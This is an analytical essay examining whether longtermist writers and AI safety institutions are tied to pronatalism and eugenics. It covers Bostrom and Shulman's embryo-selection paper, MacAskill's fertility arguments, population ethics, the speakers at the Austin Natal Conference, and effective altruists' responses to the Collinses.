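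The email is strong evidence that a founder of longtermism once wrote something racist and meant at least part of it. It is also a reason to look harder at what he wrote about intelligence a few years later. It is poor evidence about longtermism's position on births, because the remark concerns race and intelligence, and no longtermist argument uses it as a premise. The apology is more relevant here because in it he gives his considered view of embryo selection. By the definitions used here, he accepts liberal eugenics, although he rejects "eugenics" in the word's common meaning. Readers who hoped he would deny a genetic basis for group differences were right to notice that he didn't, but his silence is not an endorsement.

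### Shulman and Bostrom on choosing embryos for intelligence

Bostrom returned to genetic choice with Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and the long-term future, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). They asked whether choosing IVF embryos for intelligence would be a curiosity or a "game-changer". They started from the premise that human capital, meaning people's skills and abilities, affects how individuals and nations fare and is a major input to science. They then considered whether this selection was feasible, how soon it might come and what it would do to society.

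Shulman and Bostrom's best-known result is a table of expected IQ gains from embryo selection. A couple's embryos would differ in IQ, as siblings do. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that discusses the table, puts the standard deviation among siblings at 7 to 11 points, compared with 15 in the general population. Shulman and Bostrom used 7.5. If a clinic could predict all of that variation, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would average 11.5 points more than one picked at random, because the highest of ten random draws averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The lowest and highest of the ten would differ by around 23 points. The blogger compares a gain of 11.5 points to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

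No clinic could make such predictions when the paper appeared. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* estimates from real genetic scores that choosing the embryo with the highest score would gain about 2.5 IQ points, less than a quarter of the figure in the table. The table shows what selection could do with a very good predictor, and it is a misreading to quote it as a description of what parents can buy.

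Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger changes from a technique that did not yet exist for humans, iterated embryo selection. It has four steps:

1. Test a number of embryos and pick those with the most desired genetic variants.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, within six months or less.
3. Cross the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

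Ten rounds would take about five years, while ten ordinary human generations take some 250. Shulman and Bostrom thought two problems could make the method less appealing. Children would be less closely related to the people who raised them, and to avoid inbreeding, a programme would need to start with many donors or use much of its selection to remove harmful recessive variants. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that ordinary embryo selection would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, and that sperm and eggs made from stem cells could permit very large ones.

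The paper is mostly a forecast. Shulman and Bostrom expected public debate to intensify once people saw genetic enhancement of intelligence as imminent. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, effective altruists' main forum, reports surveys in which between 13 and 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that approval of IVF was comparably low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that opinion changed quickly afterwards. The comparison reads more naturally as a warning that current polls are a poor guide, though a hostile reader may take it as a hint about how to win the public over. In their abstract, they recommend neither that parents use the technique nor that governments pay for it.

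*New Paper* (2013), on the website of the AI safety institution MIRI, announced a preprint about the genetic selection of children for intelligence, which Shulman had co-written while he was a MIRI research fellow. This is a single paper, and studying a practice isn't the same as promoting it, but the claim that AI safety institutions have never worked on the subject is wrong.

The paper has little to do with pronatalism. Shulman and Bostrom did not suggest that talented people should have larger families, and embryo selection changes which child a couple has but not necessarily how many children are born or which couples have them. They were interested in the effects on whole nations, though, and a government that used embryo selection to raise national ability would be practising eugenics in the broad sense.

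### MacAskill on falling fertility

MacAskill discussed birth rates in his chapter on economic stagnation, where he argued that new discoveries keep getting harder to make and that fertility falls as countries grow richer. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical review on the academic blog Crooked Timber, identifies the Stanford economist Chad Jones as MacAskill's main authority for the long-run version of this argument.

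The two trends are worse together than apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that steady progress requires 2 per cent more researchers every year while the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year. The share of people working as researchers would then have to double about every 23 years. If it started at one person in a thousand, everybody would have to be a researcher after roughly 230 years. Progress would slow long before that. MacAskill considers such a slowdown dangerous because a civilisation could get stuck at a stage where it can engineer pathogens but can't protect itself from them.

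Business Insider's profile of the Collinses described cloning or genetically optimising a small group of people as one "solution" that MacAskill had offered. MacAskill did write that biotechnology might be "another pathway to rebooting growth". Cloning scientists as able as Einstein and training them from an early age, or engineering people to be better researchers, "could compensate for having fewer people overall", he wrote. In the next sentence, he cautioned that the technology might not be feasible and that he expected legal bans and strong social norms against it, especially against the radical versions needed to multiply research effort many times over. He added that human cloning is already within technological reach and that the world has decided against it.

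He was listing a possibility and did not recommend it. Business Insider's word "solution" correctly identifies the problem the idea would solve, but misleadingly suggests that he wanted someone to try it. A critic may reasonably dislike the even tone in which he discusses cloned Einsteins as one of several ways to sustain growth, but that is a different complaint from saying he recommended cloning.

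MacAskill has since turned to AI. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that he now works on preparing for human-level AI, which he thinks could arrive within a few years. In *Better Futures*, a later series of essays, he proposes work on AI rights, the governance of space and collective decision-making. People who expect powerful AI soon have less reason than most to worry about birth rates, at least for the sake of science. If machines can do research, a shortage of human researchers no longer limits progress, and a child born today could not join a laboratory for more than 20 years anyway.

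### Whether longtermists ought to be pronatalists

Longtermists' principles might still commit them to pronatalism, whatever they have written. Whether they do is a question for population ethics, the study of how to judge actions that affect who is born, how many people are born and how well they live. It became a distinct subject with Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill calls population ethics crucial to longtermism because it "greatly affects how we should evaluate the end of civilisation", as quoted in Schliesser's *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that* (2023).

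On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being, added up over everyone who ever lives. Suppose 10 billion people each have a life worth 80 units of well-being, for a total of 800 billion. A world of 12 billion people with lives worth 70 units each has a total of 840 billion and is therefore better, although everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the first. Parfit showed that the same reasoning favours an enormous population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one that flourishes, and called this the repugnant conclusion. Many philosophers reject the total view because of it. But someone who accepts the view has to agree that an additional happy child makes the world better if nothing else changes, which looks a lot like pronatalism.

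Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling space. He put the number of stars in the local supercluster of galaxies at about 10 trillion and supposed that each could support about 10 billion people, so every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. He still concluded that a utilitarian who accepts the total view should put safety ahead of speed, almost regardless of the exact numbers. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can only bring settlement forward by years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so reducing the risk of losing that future by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Later longtermists have mostly followed him. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they usually use the phrase for a future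 that fails to happen, not one that merely arrives late.

The same arithmetic applies to births. Suppose 10 billion people are born each century and humanity could last another 100 million years, or a million centuries. Then 10 million billion people could still be born. A very successful pronatalist campaign might add a billion births this century. A safety measure that lowers the chance of imminent extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point would save, in expectation, a trillion future lives, a thousand times as many as the campaign would add.

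This result depends on the campaign having no lasting effect. If it made every later generation 10 per cent larger, it would add a million billion people, as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points. A longtermist would have to take such a policy very seriously. But it is hard to see how child benefits in the 2030s could determine the population thousands of years from now, which will probably depend much more on resources and technology. If humanity is going to fill whatever space it has, extra births today only make that happen sooner, and Bostrom's argument shows that this has little value.

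Low fertility could also be a danger in itself. If it made extinction or permanent stagnation much more likely, longtermists would have to rank it with engineered pathogens. Musk's warnings about the collapse of civilisation would justify that ranking if they were true, and MacAskill makes a more careful argument based on stagnation. Both arguments depend on forecasts about economies and technology that many longtermists don't share. A longtermist can expect birth rates to recover, or automation to make up for the missing workers.

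Longtermists also don't have to accept the total view. On a person-affecting view, people have obligations only to those who exist now or will exist anyway, so nobody is worse off for never having been born. Bostrom calculated that extinction would then be bad mainly because it would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion or so people alive at the time. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, but it wouldn't outweigh everything else. This view gives people no reason to have more children for the children's own sake.

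### Hughes's progressive pronatalism

A few writers derive pronatalism from longtermist premises, and they aren't all on the right. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, tried to do so in a talk in Montenegro in May 2024, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published. He argued that policies to keep the world's population growing could matter as much as preventing humanity's collective suicide, since more lives mean more well-being if everything else is equal. As the calculation above shows, this is plausible only if the growth lasts.

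Hughes's practical case concerns this century. He cited projections from IIASA, an Austrian research institute, in which the world's population peaks in the 2080s, or in the 2060s if fertility falls faster. In the lower projection it drops to 8 billion by 2100, and the proportion of old people doubles or triples. Fewer workers would have to support more pensioners. Hughes concluded that both the living and the unborn would be better off if populations aged and shrank more slowly. He wants generous child allowances, parental leave, and free childcare, healthcare, school lunches and higher education, but he rejects any restriction on reproductive freedom. He holds that public policy should never value one's own descendants above other people's, which would rule out the Collinses' plan for a dynasty as a goal of public policy.

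Hughes raised several difficulties himself. Pronatalist payments in countries from Denmark to Japan have had only marginal effects on birth rates, though he thinks no country has yet offered enough. Automation might support an ageing society without more workers. He also thinks people know so little about the distant future that its moral weight should shrink to nothing by 2100. In his weighting of the interests of people now alive, an action that brings benefits in 2035 counts six times as much as an identical one that brings them in 2080. Including babies likely to be born this century lowers the ratio only to four. Giving no weight to anything after 2100 removes most of what makes the argument longtermist and leaves a good but ordinary social-democratic case for free childcare.

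A writer for the Prindle Institute, a centre for ethics, argues against pronatalism in general that success would only postpone the dangers of an ageing population, because avoiding them takes endless population growth, which is impossible on a planet with finite resources. Growth does have to stop at some point, but the claim that only endless growth can avoid these dangers goes too far. A population that has just enough children to replace itself eventually settles into a constant mix of ages, as long as lifespans don't keep rising. Hughes doubts that fertility will return to that level this century, but even a slower decline would give pension systems more time to adjust.

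### The missing premise about heredity

A longtermist needs a further premise to get from these arguments to selective pronatalism, because the arguments do not specify who should have the additional children. On the total view, a good life counts the same whether the parents are engineers or bus drivers. The pensioners in Hughes's argument need workers and carers, and most of those jobs do not require exceptional talent.

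The first addition, from Anomaly's *Public goods and procreation* (2014), is that some children will do much more for other people than others will. Anomaly wrote that "some (but not all) children" produce value for future people that nobody pays them for, and asked whether different laws, social norms or access to embryo selection might improve the overall result of people's reproductive choices. Many longtermists would accept that children's contributions will differ this much, since MacAskill's worry about stagnation is largely about too few researchers. But this doesn't imply that researchers should have more children. If talent depends mostly on schooling, nutrition and opportunity, the sensible response is to find the able children who get none of these and teach them.

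Selective pronatalists must add a second belief, that parents pass on the relevant abilities genetically, and strongly enough to predict from the parents which children will contribute most. They also have to believe that raising the birth rate of parents with those abilities would work better or sooner than education, immigration or AI. The evidence for these beliefs comes from genetics and economics. Longtermism has no bearing on whether they are true, although it can make them seem more important to someone who already holds them.

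Longtermist authors have come close to this premise more than once. Shulman and Bostrom relied on genetic differences in intelligence between siblings, which give no reason to prefer one couple's children to another's because siblings have the same parents. MacAskill imagined engineering better researchers because he expected too few people overall. Only Bostrom's 2002 passage links intelligence to who is having children, and he thought the effect would come too late to matter.

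## Who spoke at the Natal Conference

Longtermist authors wrote little about whose children should be born. Speakers at the Natal Conference, the American pronatalists' main gathering, said more about this, and critics often treat its line-ups as representative of the movement. The line-ups are also evidence of whether AI safety institutions took up the pronatalist cause, because some of their staff would probably have spoken at the conference if they had.

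### Two weekends in Austin

Kevin Dolan, a conservative Mormon and father of six, organised both conferences. He worked as a data scientist for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton until 2021, when anti-fascist activists revealed that he ran an anonymous Twitter account with ties to a far-right Mormon movement. Mother Jones calls his posts from that time openly racist, antisemitic and homophobic. He then founded the EXIT Group, a men's fraternity whose members are preparing for the collapse of American society, according to Politico's *The Far Right’s Campaign to Explode the Population*. He had the idea for a conference after watching a Tucker Carlson documentary about falling testosterone, The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported.

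Dolan's newsletter, Bennett's Phylactery, announced that the conference had no political goal except "a world in which our children can have children". In EXIT Podcast's *48*, he said he would open with the economics of an ageing population because "that's the easiest stuff to talk about", then move on to the cultures that would disappear. He predicted roughly four adult dependants for every working-age family in the United States, which looks far too high. Mother Jones cites a projection that 23 per cent of Americans will be over 65 in 2050. If about 55 per cent are then of working age, there will be fewer than one pensioner for every working-age couple.

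He was less guarded on a podcast in June 2023, where he said that the pronatalist and eugenic positions are "very much aligned" (Bingamon and Thompson 2023, *The Eugenic Circus Comes to Town*).

About a hundred people came to the first conference, at Austin's LINE Hotel on 1 and 2 December 2023. A $500 ticket covered a day of talks and a party. Guests who paid $1,000 and passed "some light vetting" could also join the speakers in closed workshops on the second day. The second conference, on 28 and 29 March 2025, drew about 200 people. Tickets cost $1,000 and sold out, according to The Free Press. Lim reported in The Barbed Wire, a Texas news site, that the organisers had to approve each purchase. Lisa Hagen, who covered the event for NPR, told Mosley that 95 per cent of those present were men.

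The second conference met at a hotel and conference centre owned by the University of Texas, with an opening dinner at the state history museum across the street. A small group of mostly masked protesters (one speaker counted eight, The Free Press ten) shouted at arriving guests, calling them eugenicists, racists and Nazis. A university spokesperson told The Austin Chronicle that the law requires the centre to accept bookings regardless of viewpoint (*Eugenics Controversy Looms Over Natal Conference at UT’s AT&T Center*).

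Web and news searches in December 2026 found no third conference or successor, though they could easily have missed a small or private meeting.

### The line-ups

The advance list for 2023 had 16 names, and some changed before the event. Mark Regnerus, a University of Texas sociologist, was on it at first, but his name was later missing. Together, reporters and attendees name 15 speakers for 2023 and 21 for 2025, including Dolan and one moderator. Some of these names come only from advance publicity, so a few of these people may not have spoken. Several speakers would fit more than one row of the table.

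| Type | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious and family traditionalists | Brit Benjamin, Pat Fagan, Peachy Keenan | Jeremy Carl, Keenan, Catherine Pakaluk, Terry Schilling, Scott Yenor |
| Right-wing and far-right media, publishing and politics | Michael Anton, Ben Braddock, Kevin Dolan, Charles Haywood, Raw Egg Nationalist | Dolan, Jonathan Keeperman, Jack Posobiec, Raw Egg Nationalist, Steve Turley |
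| Writers on genetics, intelligence or race | Edward Dutton, Diana Fleischman, Razib Khan | Khan, Jordan Lasker (known as Crémieux) |
| Embryo-screening advocates and executives | Jonathan Anomaly | Anomaly, and the founder of a start-up (not named) |
| Technologists | Malcolm and Simone Collins, Indian Bronson | Malcolm and Simone Collins |
| Economists, demographers and writers on fertility | None | Bryan Caplan, Robin Hanson (moderator), Dan Hess, Gale Pooley, Lyman Stone |
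| Other | None | Alex Petkas, a classicist |

The table lists Fagan and Anton only for 2023, when Politico and Mother Jones place them at the conference. The Daily Citizen, published by the Christian group Focus on the Family, listed them for 2025, but no account of that year's event describes either of them speaking. The Austin Chronicle calls the Collinses organisers of the 2025 conference, but Mother Jones says they had no official part in running it.

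The biggest change between the two years was the arrival of people who study birth rates. Bingamon and Thompson complained that the 2023 list included none of the field's many academics, although Dean Spears, an economic demographer who expects the world's population to peak between the 2060s and the 2080s, works at the university in the same city. By 2025 Dolan had recruited Stone, a demographer at the Institute for Family Studies, and several economists. The far right was still involved. NPR's *They say they want Americans to have more babies* (2025) reports that Haywood, a 2023 speaker, and Keeperman's company, Passage Publishing, sponsored the second conference. Passage sells books that argue Black people are inherently more criminal and less intelligent than white people.

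Fewer technologists attended than the phrase "Silicon Valley pronatalism" suggests. *The Natalism Conference*, an attendee's account of the 2025 event published in From the New World, describes a crowd made up mainly of agreeable social conservatives from think tanks. Some biotech founders came, but the leaders and almost all the employees of the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Founders Fund and the defence companies Palantir and Anduril stayed away. Elon Musk was not a listed speaker, though the conference had invited him to attend and displayed one of his posts on its home page.

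### What speakers said about whose births matter

Speakers talked about genetics most openly in 2023. Fleischman, an evolutionary biologist, and Anomaly argued, in Politico's paraphrase, that "genetics are destiny". Fleischman spoke at length about how people with mental illness tend to marry one another and pass on the genes involved, then caught herself, saying "I shouldn't say Good quality children". Khan, a science blogger, pointed out that Ethiopia had nearly as many births in 2020 as all of Europe. Indian Bronson, the pseudonymous co-founder of a matchmaking service, described the goal as "more, better people".

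The speakers disagreed on what "better" meant. Keenan, a pseudonymous writer affiliated with the right-wing think tank the Claremont Institute, took it to mean conservative. She urged the audience to "seize the means of reproduction" and outbreed liberals, who in her view were having at most two children. Fagan, who directs an institute on marriage and religion at the Catholic University of America, said good children come from stable, two-parent Christian homes. Haywood, a former shampoo manufacturer, wanted workplaces that favour men and said society should stigmatise women who have careers. Men in the audience cheered, though a few women told Politico afterwards that they disagreed.

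The Austin Chronicle takes the talk of outbreeding liberals to imply that political beliefs are genetic. It quotes Keenan as saying that "the anti-natalists are sterilizing themselves", but her remark doesn't imply that beliefs are genetic, because her plan would work just as well if children learned their politics at home. Conservatives who want to outnumber liberals by raising more conservative children are trying to change a population's opinions. That isn't eugenics in the sense used here, although it ranks births by the parents' politics, and liberals have good reason to dislike it.

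Dolan himself thinks in terms of heredity. According to NPR, he has said on his podcast that modern culture and government policy have produced a "badly dysfunctional" "breeding system" that devalues excellence, and that he hopes the conference will help like-minded people breed an "aristocratic class". On his newsletter he argues for "selective breeding", though he says biology is only part of excellence. These ideas are eugenic in the broad sense. Because Dolan chose the guests, his views reveal much more about the conference than a stray remark from one of them.

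The speeches in 2025 were tamer. Dolan's staff turned away Kiera Butler of Mother Jones at the door, but she obtained recordings. She found nearly all the speeches bland and heard nobody use the phrase "bad genes". Posobiec, who had helped spread the Pizzagate conspiracy theory, was the exception. He told the opening dinner that the left "want us dead" and called natalism "our sword and shield" in a war for Western civilisation. Keeperman talked about parents who wear themselves out driving children from one activity to the next. Lasker, whom The Austin Chronicle connects with race science, presented a paper on Mongolia, where medals for mothers had not raised fertility.

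The speakers may have been careful about what they said. The From the New World account estimates that there was one journalist for every three attendees, and reports frank discussion of immigration and welfare only at the parties afterwards. Compact's *Can Natalism Be Normal?* (2025), by another attendee, reports that many participants were openly enthusiastic about trying to "outbreed the left". But if the recordings are complete, the 2025 programme contained very little eugenics, and critics who want to show that the movement is eugenic have better evidence in what Dolan and some of his speakers have said elsewhere.

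### Traditionalists and embryo selection

Religious traditionalists and technologists disagree most sharply about IVF and embryo selection, and in 2025 they mostly avoided the subject on stage. According to From the New World, speakers handled biotechnology with "passive-aggressive jabs rather than informed debate". Two Catholic speakers described their planned talks in Catholic News Agency's *Catholic perspectives set to weigh in at upcoming natalism conference*, and neither mentioned embryos. Pakaluk, an economist with eight children, planned to speak about the limits of policy and about religious communities that have large families anyway. Schilling, a father of seven who runs the American Principles Project, planned to speak about fatherhood.

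Keenan, who is also Catholic, came closest to a direct challenge. She said a healthy movement must be about "more than numbers and technology" and must rest on maternal love. She also said that if the audience's parents could have screened their children's genes, almost nobody there would exist, because the parents would have picked healthier, better-looking and cleverer siblings.

Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, replied in *Reflections on Natal-Con* on Bet On It that nobody there would exist if their fathers had crossed their legs one extra time before conception either. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Almost any change in the circumstances of conception produces a different person, so the person who would otherwise have existed can hardly complain of being worse off. Caplan is right that screening is not special in this respect, but Keenan could answer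 that parents who screen examine a particular embryo and turn it down, which a man who crosses his legs does not do.

Caplan also argued that it is absurd for supporters of abortion rights to object to embryo selection. He would forbid governments to control reproduction and leave individuals free to choose. The comparison with abortion has no force against traditionalists, most of whom oppose abortion too. It does not settle the question for anyone else either, since a person can think a choice should be legal and still think it is a bad one.

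Some of the plainest opposition came from Patrick Brown, a conservative who works on family policy and who was not on the programme. In *A Pro-Natalism for Normies* (The Dispatch, 2025), he wrote that companies offering to screen embryos for disease open the door to choosing them for IQ, and that this is "paving a path toward eugenics". He wanted conservatives to help young couples marry earlier and to stop sharing a stage with online racists and with billionaires who have "an unhealthy obsession with IQ". He also objected to treating babies as entries on a spreadsheet, which is much the same complaint that critics on the left make about longtermists.

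Genetics companies were more visible at a penthouse party the Collinses helped organise the night before the conference. According to Mother Jones, one guest had co-founded Heritage Molecular, a firm that says it engineers human embryos to order, and another ran Minicircle, which works on gene editing. But Simone Collins, who had used embryo screening herself, told Butler at the party that IVF "isn't going to move the needle on birth rates". If she is right, embryo selection does almost nothing for the movement's declared aim, and people who want it must have some other reason.

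The two camps have remained allied anyway. Caplan noticed that no religious attendee seemed to mind when Khan, an avowed atheist, spoke about the "trad-tech alliance", and Butler found that both camps broadly supported the Republican Party. Oberman argues, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, that they also cooperate against contraception, partly by undermining public trust in hormonal methods. In a 2023 talk that fits this description, Braddock, a magazine editor, claimed that birth control pills permanently damage women's fertility. But the From the New World account argues that the traditionalists badly underestimate how much people in technology hate anyone who would criminalise biotechnologies.

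### Comparing the speakers with AI safety institutions

The two line-ups include 29 named people, seven of whom appear in both years. No account of either conference describes any of them as an employee or board member of the AI safety institutions chosen for comparison, which include MIRI and the safety teams of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

This comparison relies on how reporters, attendees and organisers described each speaker's work. It does not draw on the institutions' own staff and board lists, so it could miss an advisory post or a past job that those descriptions left out. It is inconclusive for speakers whose names are unknown, such as the start-up founder, and less reliable for those who use pseudonyms.

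The nearest match is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who moderated a debate between Caplan and Hess in 2025 and hosted the singles' mixer. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 213*, an interview with Hanson about falling fertility, introduces him as a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom founded that institute, which studied the dangers of AI among other subjects and closed in April 2024, almost a year before Hanson went to Austin. Hanson had also debated Yudkowsky at length over how suddenly AI might overtake human abilities, taking the less alarmed side, and MIRI published the exchange as a book. His case shows that a person can be involved in both groups and take both subjects seriously, but he was a professor with an outside affiliation and did not speak for any AI safety institution.

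Bingamon and Thompson report that an Estonian technology billionaire, whom they do not name, supported the Collinses' charity, Pronatalist.org, when it started in 2021. The description fits Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Even if he is the donor, the article shows only that he funded a charity belonging to two of the speakers, not that he funded the conference.

The lack of a direct match doesn't rule out occasional contact or private sympathy, because AI safety is a small field and a list of 29 people drawn from American conservatism would probably include nobody from it by chance. It does count against an institutional commitment, because such commitments are easy to see on these lists. At least five named speakers (Anton, Carl, Keenan, Raw Egg Nationalist and Yenor) had ties to the Claremont Institute, and Bingamon and Thompson also mention two editors of its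 online magazine. Nothing similar appears for any AI safety institution.

The speaker lists show whom the organisers invited, and Dolan deliberately invited people others shun. He told NPR that refusing everyone who has been called racist would exclude "an incredible percentage" of thoughtful people. The speakers who accepted didn't necessarily agree with one another. Simone Collins called Haywood's opinions "so dumb". Caplan thought all four speakers at the opening dinner were embarrassingly bad. He said he was only slightly uncomfortable about appearing beside people who might be evil, because avoiding everyone with bad associates would leave him almost alone. The lists can also omit people who were willing to come. Simone Collins said that at least six women withdrew from the 2025 programme because they were pregnant, according to Jacobin's *“NatalCon” and the Contradictions of the Pronatalist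 Right*.

The speaker lists are least informative about the audience and the closed sessions. Several people who attended the private workshops in 2023 told Politico that Jared Taylor, who publishes the white supremacist magazine American Renaissance, had mingled with the guests there. He was not among the announced speakers. The From the New World account describes a party after the 2025 conference where its author discussed the connection between fertility and singularitarianism, one of the seven TESCREAL ideologies. He does not name the people he talked to, and an AI safety researcher could have been one of them without appearing on any programme.

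## How effective altruists received the pronatalists who approached them

In 2022, before the first Natal Conference, Malcolm and Simone Collins tried to persuade effective altruists to adopt demographic collapse as a "cause area", one of the problems that compete for the movement's money and talent. In his EA Forum profile, Malcolm Collins called himself "a long-time EA" and said a student had only recently talked him into posting there. Members gave their reasons in writing, so their response is better evidence than a speaker list.

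### The case the Collinses made

The couple wrote *Demographic Collapse* (2022) with a forum member called hath. Their starkest example of falling birth rates around the world was South Korea, where they expected fertility to reach 0.7 births per woman within two years. At that rate, 100 Koreans have 35 children, about 12 grandchildren and about 4 great-grandchildren. The Collinses thought shrinking cities would run out of money long before they emptied. In their example, a city spends half its budget on pensions and debt. If its tax base shrinks by 30 per cent, those bills stay the same and the money for everything else falls by 60 per cent. They offered Detroit as a model, though they admitted that it had lost its people to industrial decline rather than low fertility.

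The couple's other main argument applied the dysgenic hypothesis to the temperament of effective altruists instead of to intelligence. From living among effective altruists, they guessed that members of the movement have about 0.7 children each, and they complained that its annual survey didn't seem to ask about children. They suggested that the movement's ideas might be a "sterilizing meme". Because they think genes influence traits such as altruism and openness to outsiders, they expected evolution to select against these traits and leave humanity more tribal and dogmatic.

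They thought governments were unlikely to solve the problem. They had more hope for artificial wombs and for new cultures that celebrate large families, though they warned that both could turn out badly. They also mentioned, in passing, an argument that more genetic screening of embryos would make the world better. Asking altruists to have more children so that their genes survive is voluntary, positive eugenics in the broad sense of the word. But the couple also wanted to save small groups such as the Parsis from dying out, which has little to do with talent.

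### The "faction" remark and the warning

On 12 November 2022, as FTX collapsed, Simone Collins wrote in a text message that "our faction" was now "100X more likely to become a real, dominant faction" in effective altruism. She described it as more conservative, pronatalist and likely to fund itself. Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's largest donors, and she probably reasoned that losing his money would not hurt people who had never depended on it.

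Julia Black quoted the message in her Business Insider profile five days later. Simone Collins later wrote on the forum that she had seen an opportunity for the community to turn from "performative progressivism" to "genuinely impactful issues". She was explaining what the couple wanted influence for, but she didn't take back their hope of gaining it.

A forum member posted extracts from the profile and warned of a possible "opportunistic power grab". The member wanted nothing to do with people focused on "genetic improvement and low birth rates in 'Western Civilization'", and asked whether MacAskill or the movement could clearly dissociate themselves from the faction. Many readers downvoted the post, and the member added a note saying this was fine because the profile wasn't very good and probably wasn't worth most people's time. The thread later had a net score of 34.

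One commenter objected that such warnings could make it politically unacceptable within the movement to explore pronatalists' questions or to find their arguments compelling. The author replied that nobody should have to refute flat-earthers before warning that they hope to take over, especially if the flat-earthers have just received a grant. Fortune (2024) reported that Jaan Tallinn had given just under half a million dollars to the Collinses' foundation. The commenter answered that everyone already agrees about the shape of the earth, while pronatalists hold a huge range of views. A third member thought the merits of having children were irrelevant, because any group that tries to co-opt an altruistic movement for its own cause is a danger.

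Effective altruists disagreed about how to treat an unwelcome idea, and hardly any of them defended the Collinses' version of pronatalism. One commenter strongly endorsed pronatalism but didn't fear the collapse of civilisation and doubted that raising Western birth rates would achieve much. Another, a parent who wanted more children, knew of no historical society that averaged eight children per family and thought the couple "hilariously wrong" about their chances of taking over.

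The thread also seems to have drawn downvotes to the Collinses' own post. The thread's author noted that readers had downvoted the post heavily after someone linked to it in the discussion, and a later commenter gave its score as -38. The forum gives established members more voting power, so the score doesn't show how many readers downvoted the post. That commenter suspected that many readers had rejected a plausible premise, that populations will shrink, because it is one step away from the conclusion that governments should make women have more children.

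### Heredity and the "right people"

A member named Tessa criticized the post most forcefully, objecting to its "unsubtle currents of genetic determinism", homophobia and ethnonationalism. Tessa argued that effective altruists should give everyone's interests equal weight, and that wanting the right people to have children contradicts this.

Tessa also rejected a passage by the longtermist philosopher Nick Beckstead, which critics of the movement often quote. In his 2013 thesis, Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. He ranked lives by what they contribute to other people, as selective pronatalists do when they rank births, though he was not writing about genes or births himself.

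The accusation of homophobia was mostly unfair. The Collinses had written that cultures hostile to gay people tend to have more children, and they presented this as a danger. In reply, Malcolm Collins cited a study which found that conservatives' larger families had raised the number of American adults opposed to same-sex marriage by 17 per cent between 2004 and 2018. But public support for same-sex marriage rose steeply over the same years, so changes of mind had a far larger effect than differences in births. The study also doesn't show that genes were responsible, since children learn opinions from their parents.

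Simone Collins replied that the couple were not trying to make sure "the right" people have children and only wanted cultures and ethnic groups to survive. Her reply is hard to reconcile with Malcolm Collins's later remark to HOPE not hate's undercover reporter about wanting elites to have children.

### Immigration, AI and the pace of decline

The Collinses doubted that immigration could make up for missing births. They wrote that it would be unethical to import Africans for the explicit purpose of supporting retired white people. A commenter called this "a terrible argument" that ignored people who choose to migrate. Malcolm Collins then made a better argument, that immigration remains an option only while other countries stay poor enough to have high birth rates. He added that Latin America's birth rate had already fallen below replacement. He is probably right about the long run, but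 immigration could still give rich countries several decades to adjust.

Those decades matter a great deal to people who expect powerful AI soon. Several commenters thought that machines would replace the missing workers, and one expected that AI would be able to transform the economy in less than 20 years. The Collinses themselves had called AI "by far the biggest wild card", but Simone Collins objected that people could dismiss any problem this way, including climate change. Her objection has some force, but AI is a better reason to set aside a problem that will peak late this century than to set aside malaria, which kills children now.

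On LessWrong, Malcolm Collins wrote that collapsing birth rates were probably a big deal "assuming we solve AI alignment". The only person who replied thought this caveat didn't go far enough. On this view, birth rates matter only if AI arrives late, because AI that does what people want would solve such problems as quickly as hostile AI would make them irrelevant.

The couple's economic argument also relied on the weak premise that productivity rises linearly while populations shrink exponentially. A commenter asked whether this was true. American output per person has compounded at about 2 per cent a year for 60 years. With 0.7 births per woman and 30 years between generations, a population eventually shrinks by about 3.4 per cent a year. If productivity kept growing at 2 per cent, total output would fall by about 1.5 per cent a year, but each worker would still produce more each year.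 Korea would have a serious problem with the number of pensioners per worker, but its economy would not fail for the reason the Collinses gave.

In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (August 2022), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular among rationalists, called the claim that underpopulation could cause human extinction "100% false". He accepted that it could make life unpleasant in some countries, but didn't rank it among his main worries. He pointed out that it makes little sense to fear both a shortage of workers and machines taking their jobs, and that workers can expect better pay when they are scarce.

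Alexander was too confident about the dates. He thought the population would take centuries to fall below its 2022 level of about 8 billion. In the lower projection that James Hughes cited in 2024, it is back at 8 billion by 2100, which is still nowhere near extinction. Alexander also headed one part of his essay "Dysgenics Is Real But Pretty Slow". Much like Bostrom in 2002, he accepted the premise that critics find most offensive but denied that the problem was urgent. A rationalist can therefore reject pronatalism as a priority while still accepting the belief about heredity behind its selective form.

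### Whether campaigns raise births, and at what cost

The Collinses conceded much of the case against pronatalist policy. They reported that Hungary's programme had failed and that Poland's had raised births by at most 6 per cent, while they thought a lasting rise of at least 25 per cent was necessary. They had founded Pronatalist.org partly to influence policy, but emphasised legislation less after concluding that it probably wouldn't work. They proposed instead to design family cultures that last for generations, but acknowledged that there was little research on how to do this.

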